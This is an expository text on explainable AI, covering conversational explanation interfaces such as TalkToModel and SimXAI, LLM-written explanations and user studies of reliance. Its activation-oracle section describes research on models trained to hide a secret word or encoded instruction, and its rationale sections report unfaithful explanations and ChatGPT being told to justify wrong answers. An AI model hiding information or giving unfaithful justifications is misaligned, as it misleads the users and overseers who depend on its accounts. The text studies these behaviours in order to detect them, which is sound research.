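In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 participants which attributes of computer-generated animals a classifier relied on. The researchers knew the right answers because they controlled the images. Participants who simply compared images with the classifier's outputs did better than those who saw concepts extracted from the network. Counterfactual images did about as well as the simple comparison overall and helped with some attributes. The study didn't test heatmaps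 or concepts that people had named, so it is mainly evidence against showing users raw extracted concepts. Anyone who builds a concept explanation can easily run the same comparison, since it needs only a set of images and the model's labels for them.

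## Building an interface that answers questions about a model

Sufficient parts, rules and concepts are each better than a heatmap for answering some questions, but someone has to know which method to run. With a conversational interface, the user types a question in ordinary words and the software picks a method that can answer it.

An interface that answers questions about a model has two layers. The conversational layer interprets the user's question and words the answer. The explanation methods beneath it compute the answer, for example by running the model on a changed input, calculating Shapley values or looking up an error rate. Either layer can fail while the other works.

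### One question from start to finish

Suppose the model outputs yes for the picture with patches A, B and C, and a user asks, "Would it still output yes if C were covered?" The software then goes through five steps.

1. It interprets the question as a "what if" question, because she wants to know about a changed input.
2. It chooses a function that runs the model on an altered picture.
3. It fills in the function's arguments, which are the details the function needs. Here they are the picture on the screen and the change to make: cover C and leave A and B visible.
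4. It runs the function, which returns yes for Model 1 and no for Model 2.
5. It reports the result in a sentence.

The two models have the same heatmap, but the answer to this question distinguishes them. A mistake at any step can still spoil the answer. If the software chose feature attribution in step 2, the user would learn that C accounts for two thirds of the output, and she would probably expect a no from Model 1 as well.

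Step 3 becomes difficult when she follows up with "And A?", because she could mean covering A instead of C or covering both. Model 1 outputs yes in the first case and no in the second. In step 5, the software could correctly report Model 1's yes but add that the model doesn't use C. The function didn't return that claim, and the claim is false because C decides the output whenever A is covered.

### What EQUAS learned from static explanations

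EQUAS, the Explainable Question Answering System, was part of the Explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its purpose was to explain a neural network's answers, mainly in visual question answering, where the network answers questions about a picture. Despite its name, it didn't start out as an interface for asking about a model. Defence Online (2018) announced it as the first neural network able to explain itself.

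*Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) looks back on the project. The team began with heatmaps, English sentences and lists of features. These helped people estimate how competent the system was, but only slightly improved their predictions of whether it would succeed on a particular example.

The team got one of its better results by answering a "why not" question. To explain why a classifier had labelled a bird an Eared Grebe instead of a Horned Grebe, software searched a photograph of each species for a pair of small matching regions, chosen so that pasting the Horned Grebe's region over the Eared Grebe's would push the classifier towards "Horned Grebe". Lay people learning to tell similar birds apart saw such pairs whenever they chose the wrong species, and later had to identify new birds from memory. They were right 78.77% of the time,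 compared with 74.29% for learners who saw Grad-CAM maps and 71.09% for those who saw no explanation. Like the gull study, this test measured what people learned about birds, not what they learned about the classifier.

After browsing the network's answers, the team also wrote four short rules by hand as a global explanation. One rule was that the network almost always fails when it has to read letters or numbers. Online workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and those who saw the rules were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who didn't. The gain was small but statistically significant, and it needed no explanation algorithm.

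Ferguson and colleagues concluded that explanations become more useful when people can explore or edit them, but their evidence was mixed. When people chose among five routes proposed by a navigation program, the score for following instructions rose from 60.2% to 69.0%. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 84.6%. In another experiment, online workers tried to improve an image classifier by picking one of five features that it should count as evidence against a class. They picked a helpful feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but their mistakes were so harmful that the classifier hardly improved on average.

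### TalkToModel

The doctors and policy researchers whom Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed wanted to question a model in ordinary language. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets users do this with classifiers of tabular data, such as patient records.

TalkToModel translates each question into a small programming language. "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. The language has about two dozen operations, which select data, change values, rank features, find counterfactuals or summarise the model's errors. A grammar defines how the operations can combine, and the software adds each new dataset's feature names to that grammar. Two further operations retrieve the last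 selection of data and the last request, so the system can handle follow-ups such as "What do you predict for them?"

The translator, or parser, is a T5 language model that the team trained further for this task. Collecting real questions for every new dataset would take too long, so the team wrote 687 question templates with blanks, each paired with its translation. Filling the blanks with a dataset's feature names and values produces between 20,000 and 40,000 training examples. While the parser writes a translation, the software sets the probability of any ungrammatical next word to zero. The parser therefore always produces a program that can run, though it may be the wrong one.

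To test the parsers, the team wrote 50 questions about each of three datasets, and online workers reworded them. The best parser's translation exactly matched the correct one for 63.5% of questions about credit risk, 66.4% about re-arrest and 76.8% about diabetes. On combinations of operations that didn't occur in its training examples, its accuracy was only 24% to 51%. Slack and colleagues report that the grammar can express 30 of 31 questions they took from the XAI Question Bank, but users benefit only if the parser recognises the questions.

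#### Choosing the explanation method

TalkToModel also spares the user from choosing between attribution methods, as many of the interviewees had wanted. It computes SHAP values and four versions of LIME, then tests each explanation by adding small random changes to the features that the explanation ranks highest. If $f(x)$ is the model's predicted probability for the original input, the score of an explanation $\phi$ is

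$$\mathrm{Faith}(\phi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|\, f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m_k)\, \big|$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 for the $k$ highest-ranked features and 0 for the others, so the random noise $\epsilon_n$ affects only those $k$ features. $N$ is 10,000, and $K$ is half the number of features. If noise on glucose moves the prediction by 0.10 on average and noise on age moves it by 0.02, an explanation that ranks glucose first scores higher at $k = 1$ than one that ranks age first. The system uses the explanation with the highest total, or the more stable one when totals are close.

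The selected explanations beat LIME and SHAP on almost every benchmark. However, the benchmarks also measured how far the prediction moves when the top features change, so they mostly confirm that the selection does what it was built to do. The procedure can also use LIME for one patient and SHAP for the next. The two methods define importance differently, so the patients' rankings may not be comparable.

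Once the system has a result, it inserts the numbers into prewritten sentences. Slack and colleagues chose templates because a language model that writes freely may invent information.

#### Health workers and machine-learning practitioners

The user study compared TalkToModel with an open-source dashboard, in which people click through tabs of charts and tables. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, and 13 people with at least graduate-level training in machine learning. Each answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with each interface, in random order, and could choose "Could not determine". The figures in the last row of the table are approximate because they are products of the figures in the first two rows.

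| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | Practitioners, dashboard | Practitioners, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct among those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct among all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Most health workers (73.3%) said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, but only 53.8% of the practitioners agreed, even though they had correctly answered every question they attempted with it. One practitioner preferred to look at the data and draw their own conclusions.

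The study's questions suited a conversation well. A typical one was whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49, which a user can type almost word for word. To answer it on the dashboard, the user has to find the right tab, select the patient and read a ranking. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one prediction. So the study shows that people find specific facts faster and more reliably by asking for them. The study didn't test whether they could then predict what the model would do with a new patient.

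#### InterroLang

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts TalkToModel to models that classify text or answer questions about it. Its parser recognised 79% to 84% of the questions users typed during the study. The system prompts the user to clarify when several readings of a question seem likely, or when a detail is missing, such as which text she wants a counterfactual for.

In a test of simulatability, six people read explanations one after another until they felt ready to guess the model's output. They usually wanted about four. Feldhus and colleagues take this as evidence that single explanations are rarely enough, but four of the six participants had co-written the paper and knew the system well. Other users might have stopped earlier or needed more help.

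### Language models that call functions

Newer systems replace the specially trained parser with a general language model that can call functions. Developers give the language model a description of each function. For each question, the language model writes a structured request with a function's name and arguments, and ordinary software runs the function. The explainer in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) works this way to reduce the risk that the language model makes up an explanation.

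*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a conversational layer of this kind that developers can attach to existing explanation methods. SimXAI uses a fairly small language model (8 billion parameters) and needs no grammar, templates or further training. It handles each question as follows.

1. The language model decides whether the question requires a function. If not, it answers from its own knowledge and the conversation so far.
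2. Otherwise, it selects a function and takes the arguments from the question.
3. If an argument is missing, it searches the earlier conversation. If the argument isn't there either, it asks the user.
4. Software runs the function, and the language model writes a reply based on the output.

The first step suits questions about the meaning of a term. Using it for "Why did the model say yes?" would be a dangerous shortcut, because the answer would not be based on any explanation method. The third step catches missing arguments but not wrong ones. If the language model interprets "And A?" as A alone when the user meant A and C, the request is still complete, so the software runs it.

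SimXAI has 11 functions, most of which correspond to categories in the question bank. The table shows what six of them could return for the three-patch models if the local explanation used Shapley values.

| Function | Question | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What is the output? | Yes | Yes |
| Local explanation | Why is it yes? | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 |
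| How to be that | What would make it no? | Covering A and C, or B and C | Covering C, or A and B |
| How to still be this | How much can I cover without losing the yes? | A and B together, or C alone | A alone, or B alone |
| What if | What if C were covered? | Yes | No |
| Global explanation | When does it output yes? | If C is visible, or both A and B are | If C is visible along with A or B |

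The other five explain why the model didn't give an expected label, report its performance, and describe the data, the model and the meaning of its outputs.

The language model chooses among the functions based on their descriptions. The description of "how to be that" includes the function's purpose, which is to find the smallest change that would produce a target label, and a typical user question. A developer who adds a function has to describe it clearly enough to distinguish it from the rest, because a vague description can make the language model choose the wrong function. Writing a clear description still takes much less work than writing hundreds of templates.

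#### Testing the conversational layer by itself

Nguyen and colleagues tested three abilities separately. The first is parsing, which means turning the question into the right function call. The second is response-to-tool faithfulness, which means reporting correctly what the explanation method returned, without unsupported additions. The third is using the earlier conversation when a question depends on it.

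| Ability | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 462 single questions | 86% |
| Parsing | 26 questions in short conversations | 88% |
| Parsing | 40 questions in long conversations about a sentiment classifier | 92.5% |
| Parsing | 31 questions in long conversations about a heart-rate model | 96% |
| Response-to-tool faithfulness | Sentiment / heart rate | 93.6% / 91.5% |
| Use of context | Sentiment / heart rate | 90.9% / 94.7% |

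The parsing scores measure only whether SimXAI chose the right function, not the right arguments, so a request to cover A when the user meant B would count as correct. The scores for conversations come from few questions, and one more mistake would lower them by two to four percentage points. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the long conversations, in some cases after seeing the descriptions of SimXAI's functions. Real users don't know the functions and may phrase their questions in ways that are harder to parse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that earlier turns help SimXAI understand the user, but the single questions came from other datasets and may have been harder.

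To test response-to-tool faithfulness, the researchers wrote out the correct function output for each of 71 questions and checked whether the reply preserved it. A high score doesn't mean the explanation is faithful to the model, because SimXAI could perfectly report a misleading heatmap or an unstable ranking and still mislead the user.

The researchers also tested whether a second language model could replace human judges in assessing the replies. It agreed with them about faithfulness around 90% of the time, but the human judges had accepted 93.6% and 91.5% of the replies, so a program that accepted every reply would have agreed with them just as often. A developer who wants to catch bad replies automatically would need to know what share of the unfaithful replies the model detects.

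#### SimXAI against TalkToModel

In SimXAI's user study, 30 lay participants questioned a diabetes model through both TalkToModel and a version of it that used SimXAI as the conversational layer. Both versions used the same data, model and explanation methods. Participants used the two versions in random order and answered nine multiple-choice questions with each.

| | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
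|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Time in the chat | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

Twenty-four of the 30 participants preferred SimXAI to TalkToModel, and they rated it much higher for keeping track of the conversation. In one exchange, a user asked what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50 and set body mass index to 105, which changed the prediction to diabetes. SimXAI set glucose to 105, and the prediction stayed the same.

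The study compared two conversational interfaces, so it doesn't show that either would help people more than a heatmap. The new design also came with a newer and mostly larger language model, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Many questions asked for single facts, such as the highest value of a feature in the dataset. As in the earlier TalkToModel study, a good score shows that people got the information they asked for, but not necessarily that they understood the model.

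Health workers using TalkToModel got 91.8% of the questions they attempted right in the 2022 study, compared with 59.0% for lay participants in the later study. Besides having different participants, the later study deliberately included questions that depend on an earlier turn, which TalkToModel handles badly. In both studies, the team that designed the questions had also built the interface that did best. Anyone choosing between such systems should test them on questions from their own users, including follow-ups.

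### The same design with different language models

*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar interface for a model that predicts a building's electricity use. The interface has 20 functions and tells the user in a sentence what it plans to do and which functions it will call. The functions run on the owner's computers, so the company that provides the language model doesn't need to receive the data.

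The researchers tested four language models on two overlapping sets of 100 questions. This test was stricter than SimXAI's because a model had to choose the right arguments as well as the right function. For example, after a user had asked to see record 38, the model had to respond to "What is the prediction and how to change it?" with two function calls, both for record 38.

Gemini-2.5-Flash did best, with 94% correct on the first set and 93% on the second, followed by Gemini-2.0-Flash with 88% and 91%. Llama-3.3-70B reached 78% and 74%, and GPT-5-mini reached 74% and 79%.

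Krjutškov and colleagues contrast the 94% with TalkToModel's best result of 76.8%. The two systems were tested on different questions, so the gap between them is uncertain. Within Krjutškov's test, two of the four language models did about as well as TalkToModel had on its questions, so calling functions doesn't guarantee good parsing. All four models now have successors, and a developer should run a test like this again whenever the language model changes.

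Three energy specialists, with between 10 and 20 years of experience, then compared the assistant with a dashboard. They answered all 15 questions correctly with the assistant and 14 with the dashboard. All three gave the assistant the top rating for ease of use and said they would use it again. They were more reserved about trusting its outputs, with ratings between 3 and 5 out of 5. Everyone used the dashboard first, so they already knew what kind of question to expect when they used the assistant. They found the dashboard's overview useful for orienting themselves, and Krjutškov and colleagues suggest combining the two tools.

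### How errors add up

An answer is sound only if every step worked. SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of single questions, and 93.6% of its replies about the sentiment classifier were faithful to the function's output. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of answers that survive both steps is

$$0.86 \times 0.936 \approx 0.80$$

Assuming independence makes little difference, since 79.6% of the answers would be sound if the two kinds of error never affected the same question, and 86% would be if they overlapped as much as possible. Wrong arguments matter more, because the parsing score doesn't count them and they can only lower the result.

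The explanation method then adds more errors. If it were right 90% of the time, the share of sound answers would fall from 80% to 72%. The chance of getting at least one unsound answer also grows with each question. If each answer independently has an 80% chance of being sound, a user who asks five questions has a 33% chance of getting five sound answers.

Users can recover from some of these errors by rephrasing the question when the interface replies that it didn't understand. A fluent answer to the wrong question is worse, because it gives them no reason to try again. Several design choices affect how often this happens and how easily users notice it.

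### Choices for the designer

With fixed templates, the software can't add claims that the explanation method never returned. Feldhus and colleagues point out that templates make the dialogue less natural, and somebody has to write them for every function. Free wording makes it easier to respond to what the user said before, but some replies will be unfaithful. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a version of the Explainability Assistant that combines the two. The language model writes its part of the conversation freely, but the results appear in fixed templates and never go back to the language model. This prevents the language model from altering the numbers and protects patients' privacy. However, the language model can't discuss a result it hasn't received, so a question such as "Isn't that rather low?" is hard to answer. Templates are the safer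 choice for any number or label that someone will act on.

Asking the user to clarify adds a turn to the conversation, so the interface shouldn't do it every time. SimXAI asks only when it can't find an argument, while InterroLang also asks when two readings seem about equally likely. Neither rule helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong reading. When running a function takes little compute, the interface could try both readings and ask only if the results differ. For "And A?", Model 1 gives a yes under one reading and a no under the other, so the interface should ask.

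Showing the function call lets users catch misreadings of their questions. Most people can't read code, so the interface should describe the call in plain words, such as "I covered C and left A and B visible". TalkToModel's mistake about glucose was visible because its templated answer stated that body mass index was 105. An answer of "likely to have diabetes" alone would have hidden the error. Repeating the interpreted question in the answer adds only one short clause. Displaying the plan before the function runs, as the Explainability Assistant does, also lets the user stop a slow calculation that would answer the wrong question.

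A picture is useful next to the text when the question is about location, or when the user doesn't yet know what to ask. The energy specialists valued their dashboard for the second reason. With an image classifier, the interface also has to find the parts of the image the user mentions. TalkToModel, InterroLang, SimXAI and the Explainability Assistant were all built for tables or text, where "glucose" is the name of a column. To answer "Would it still predict 'train' if the rails were covered?", the interface needs another program to locate the rails, and that program can also make mistakes. The interface should therefore show the altered photograph with the answer, so the user can check that the software covered the rails and not the train.

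## Explanations written by a language model

In SimXAI and similar interfaces, explanation methods compute the answers and a language model puts them into sentences. Language models can also write longer explanations, sometimes without using an explanation method. These texts can look alike even when their content comes from different sources, and the source determines how a reader can check the content.

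| Text | Source of the content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized attribution | Numbers from a method such as SHAP | Compare the text with the numbers |
| Free rationale | Whatever the language model writes to justify an answer | Predict the explained model's outputs on related inputs, then run it |
| Activation answer | A model's internal activations, which a second model has learned to describe | Change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes |

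### Putting attributions into words

Saliency verbalization turns a saliency map or a list of feature attributions into sentences. For both three-patch models, the result might be "C mattered most, while A and B mattered equally but much less." If the language model adds "so the output depends on C", it makes a claim that the attributions don't establish and that is false for Model 1.

The language model can also get the numbers wrong. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) gives an example from a dataset about students. In the draft text, the model wrote 5 instead of 4 for how often a student goes out, reversed the direction of another feature's effect, and swapped the ranks of two features. The paper's system uses several language-model agents to find and correct such errors in texts about SHAP values. Each text covers the four most important features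 in at most ten sentences.

1. One agent, the narrator, writes a draft from a table of the features, their values and their SHAP values.
2. A second agent reads the draft and extracts the rank, sign and value that it gives for each feature. The sign is whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction.
3. Ordinary code compares these with the table and lists every mismatch.
4. The narrator rewrites the draft. In some versions, it also receives specific instructions for each correction, or comments on awkward transitions and poor logic.
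5. The cycle repeats until the code finds no mismatch or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

He and Martens tried five designs with five language models on five datasets. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the most basic design, reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90% after three rounds.

"Unfaithful" here means that a text disagrees with the SHAP table, so the test measures response-to-tool faithfulness. It covers only ranks, signs and values. If a draft claimed that going out lowers grades because it leaves less time for homework, the code would have nothing to check that reason against. A designer could forbid such causal claims, or mark them as the language model's own guesses. Mistakes that the second agent misses also get through, because the cycle stops when the values that agent extracts match the table.

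### Rationales for an answer

A free rationale is text that a language model generates to justify an answer, either its own or another model's. Language models learn from human writing, so they are good at producing the reasons a person would give. Suppose a model labels a photograph "Marsh Wren" because of the reeds in the background. The rationale may still mention the white eyebrow stripe, since that is how birdwatchers identify the species. Most birdwatchers would be convinced because the bird does have the stripe, but the rationale would give the wrong reason for the model's answer.

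Some rationales are written by a different model from the one they are supposed to explain. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had ChatGPT explain answers from BERT, an older language model. They gave ChatGPT a passage, a question and BERT's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong. ChatGPT had no access to BERT's computations, so its explanations could describe them accurately only by chance.

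The system in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) was more closely connected to the classifier and wrote about chest X-rays using the classifier's image features and predicted finding. But it learned from sentences in radiologists' reports, so its training rewarded text that sounded like a radiologist's, whether or not the text reflected how the classifier reached its finding.

Reasoning models write a series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can influence the answer because the model continues from what it has already written. However, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that models are not always faithful to their traces, and that the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

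Readers can't easily tell the difference. In Palod's study, participants saw answers from DeepSeek R1 and rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of R1's own traces and for 83.0% of the justifications that DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, in which people who saw only one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones. These ratings measure plausibility, so a test of faithfulness has to involve the model's outputs.

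### Predicting the model from its explanation

Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation lets people predict what the model will do on related inputs. It applies simulatability to a single explanation in five steps.

1. The model produces an output and an explanation.
2. The testers write related inputs for which the explanation seems to imply an output.
3. A person reads the explanation and predicts the model's output for each new input, or answers "can't tell".
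4. The testers run the model on the same inputs.
5. They calculate the share of predictions that match, leaving out the "can't tell" answers.

If $e$ is the explanation, $C$ the set of inputs for which the person made a prediction, $h(x', e)$ the prediction for input $x'$ and $f(x')$ the model's actual output, the score is

$$\mathrm{precision}(e) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\,h(x', e) = f(x')\,\big]$$

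The term in the sum is 1 when the prediction matches and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the model that responds to reeds explains a label with "This is a Marsh Wren because it has a white eyebrow stripe, which House Wrens lack." The table shows a hypothetical test of this sentence.

| Related photograph | Prediction from the explanation | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| The same photo, slightly brighter | Marsh Wren | Marsh Wren |
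| A House Wren in a garden | House Wren | House Wren |
| The same bird with its stripe painted brown | House Wren | Marsh Wren |
| The same bird pasted into a garden | Marsh Wren | House Wren |
| A House Wren pasted among reeds | House Wren | Marsh Wren |
| A mallard among reeds | Can't tell | Mallard |

Two of five predictions match, so the precision is 40%. The explanation "because there are reeds in the background" would have led to five correct predictions, even though a birdwatcher would find it much less convincing.

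The test result depends heavily on which inputs the testers choose. In the first two photographs, the stripe and the reeds point to the same label, so the false explanation would get a perfect score on a test with only such photographs. Marsh Wrens usually live among reeds, so a random sample of ordinary photographs would contain few cases that separate the two explanations. The testers need to list other plausible reasons for the output and include inputs on which those reasons lead to different predictions.

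Researchers who test an explanation by asking people to predict the model's outputs should also report how many predictions people were willing to make. An explanation such as "because the model recognised this exact photograph" might score 100% on a single input and be useless for the rest. A control group should make the same predictions without the explanation, since people can often guess a model's output from their own knowledge. Even a high score shows only that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on these inputs, and the model could arrive at the same outputs in a way the explanation doesn't describe.

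Kayser and colleagues say that testing whether people can predict a model's outputs is arguably the closest proxy for full transparency. They didn't use this test for chest X-rays because they considered the predictions too nuanced and the explanations too complex. They also cite a 2020 study by Hase and others, in which people's preferences among explanations did not correlate with how well they could predict the model's outputs.

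### Asking about a model's activations

A rationale comes from a model's ordinary output. Researchers can also train a second model to answer questions about the activations the first one produces while processing a text. They can then ask it about something the first model doesn't mention or has learned to hide.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced this task and a way to create training data for it. The researchers put an instruction, such as one to speak like a pirate, before an ordinary conversation and recorded the target model's activations. GPT wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as the question "What is the assistant's style?" with the answer "Like a pirate". They then trained a decoder, a copy of the target model, to produce the right answer given the activations and the question.

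Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples of three types. The first two were Pan's questions about instructions and yes-or-no questions from seven classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the decoder received activations from a stretch of text and had to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) before or after it. Examples of this third type need no labels, so more can be made from any collection of text.

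To feed in the activations, software writes a prompt that contains the number of the layer they came from, one placeholder for each activation vector, and the question. It then changes the oracle's own activations at each placeholder, after an early layer. If $h_i$ is the oracle's activation vector at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector from the target model, the new value is

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

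The double bars stand for a vector's length. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. A target vector of (0, 2) points in the direction (0, 1), so the software adds (0, 5) and gets (3, 9). This scaling gives every added vector the same length as the vector it is added to, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers without further adjustment.

#### What the oracles found

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets. Twenty had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers recorded activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, while the best other method that read activations reached 4%. In another test, the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the oracle identified it in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the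 best other activation-reading method. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle also did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's ordinary responses.

The researchers also trained models on bad advice in one narrow area, such as risky investments, and gave the oracle the difference between the activations before and after that training. The oracle usually identified the subject of the advice, and did about as well as an existing technique that needed tuning for each task.

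An oracle might answer correctly by reconstructing the input text from the activations, which researchers call text inversion, and so tell the user nothing they couldn't have read in the prompt. The PersonaQA test guards against this. A model learns invented facts about 100 people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and then receives only "My name is Maria Silva". The favourite food isn't in the text, so the oracle has to find it in the activations. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

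These scores are impressive for such a difficult task but far too low for anyone to rely on a single answer. The oracle for the secret-word models was wrong about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. Oracles are also unnecessary for some problems. They could identify made-up statements in a model's output, but prompting a model to look for such statements also worked well.

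*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with both the LatentQA conversations and the task of predicting nearby text in the original training data. It proposes better conversations, text that the target model itself wrote, activations from several layers, and stronger injection of those activations. These changes only partly solve the problems, and text inversion still makes the oracles hard to evaluate. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also questions how well the learned mapping from activations to text generalises. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends the method to models that generate images by gradually removing noise, so users can ask about an image before it is finished.

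#### Checking an answer by intervention

An oracle's answer is a hypothesis about the target model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their question-and-answer format cannot verify hypotheses through targeted interventions, so the investigator needs other tools for that.

Suppose the oracle says that a model's secret word is "moon". The investigator can look for a direction in the activations that represents the moon, for example by comparing texts about the moon with other texts, as TCAV does for visual concepts. If $u$ is that direction, with length 1, software can remove it from the activations $h$ while the model is giving hints:

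$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

If the hints stop pointing to the moon and the model still produces sensible text about other things, this supports the oracle's answer. The investigator should repeat the test with random directions and directions for other words, because almost any large change to the activations might disrupt the hints.

If the hints stay the same, the oracle's answer about what the activations contain could still be right. The model might not use that information for its hints, or the investigator's direction might not have captured it. Sometimes testing the model's behaviour directly is easier. If the oracle's answer is that a model has learned to recommend risky investments, the investigator can ask that model for financial advice.

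### What text explanations do to people's decisions

The studies below measured whether participants accepted a model's answer. In all of them, the researchers made sure that many of the answers were wrong.

#### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. All four groups of students saw the model's answers, and three also saw extra information. In the table, recovering from wrong advice means rejecting it and choosing the correct answer.

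| Shown with the model's answer | Followed correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than ChatGPT-5 alone, which was right on 60% of the questions. That group's overall accuracy was also significantly higher than every other group's. The result for recovery is less certain because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error. Even in the best group, participants corrected less than half of the wrong advice.

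The other task was RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. Again, six of the ten answers were correct. Participants who saw a language model's explanations followed 84.2% of the correct advice but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong advice. Those who saw probabilities followed 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. Another group saw heatmaps, made by covering parts of the puzzle and recording how the model's score changed.

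The groups with AI advice got between 53.5% and 60.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 24.6% for people without it. The groups with advice did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, agreement or recovery (p = 0.055 for recovery), so the study doesn't establish that the explanations made recovery worse.

In a separate experiment, 27 students solved RAVEN puzzles alone, then saw the model's answer, and finally saw a text explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, however, rose only at the last step.

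#### Science problems that people can't check

Palod and colleagues recruited 125 high-school graduates who couldn't easily solve the study's problems themselves. Each participant saw eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for good judgments. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

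| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In their results, however, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They mention this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but of correct ones by almost 14. Reasoning traces did not change acceptance of wrong answers.

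Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce gaps of four to seven points. The main text reports no significance tests. The comparison between one-sided and two-sided arguments is still interesting because the same model wrote both. Adding the case against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of correct answers by about six.

#### Chest X-rays

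Kayser and colleagues compared text explanations with saliency maps on the same task. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each assessed 80 images with an AI suggestion such as "pneumonia", which was correct 70% of the time. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 images, with a Grad-CAM map for 20, with a text explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The same classifier made all the suggestions, although participants believed they were using four different AI models.

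Averaged over all images, none of the explanations made a significant difference. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with maps and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text, and an average of 63.8% of the time otherwise. They liked text best and maps least, and thought the model with maps was less accurate than the one with text.

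Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. This measure is separate from faithfulness, and a medically accurate explanation can be harmful when the AI's suggestion is wrong. When the suggestion was wrong and the explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

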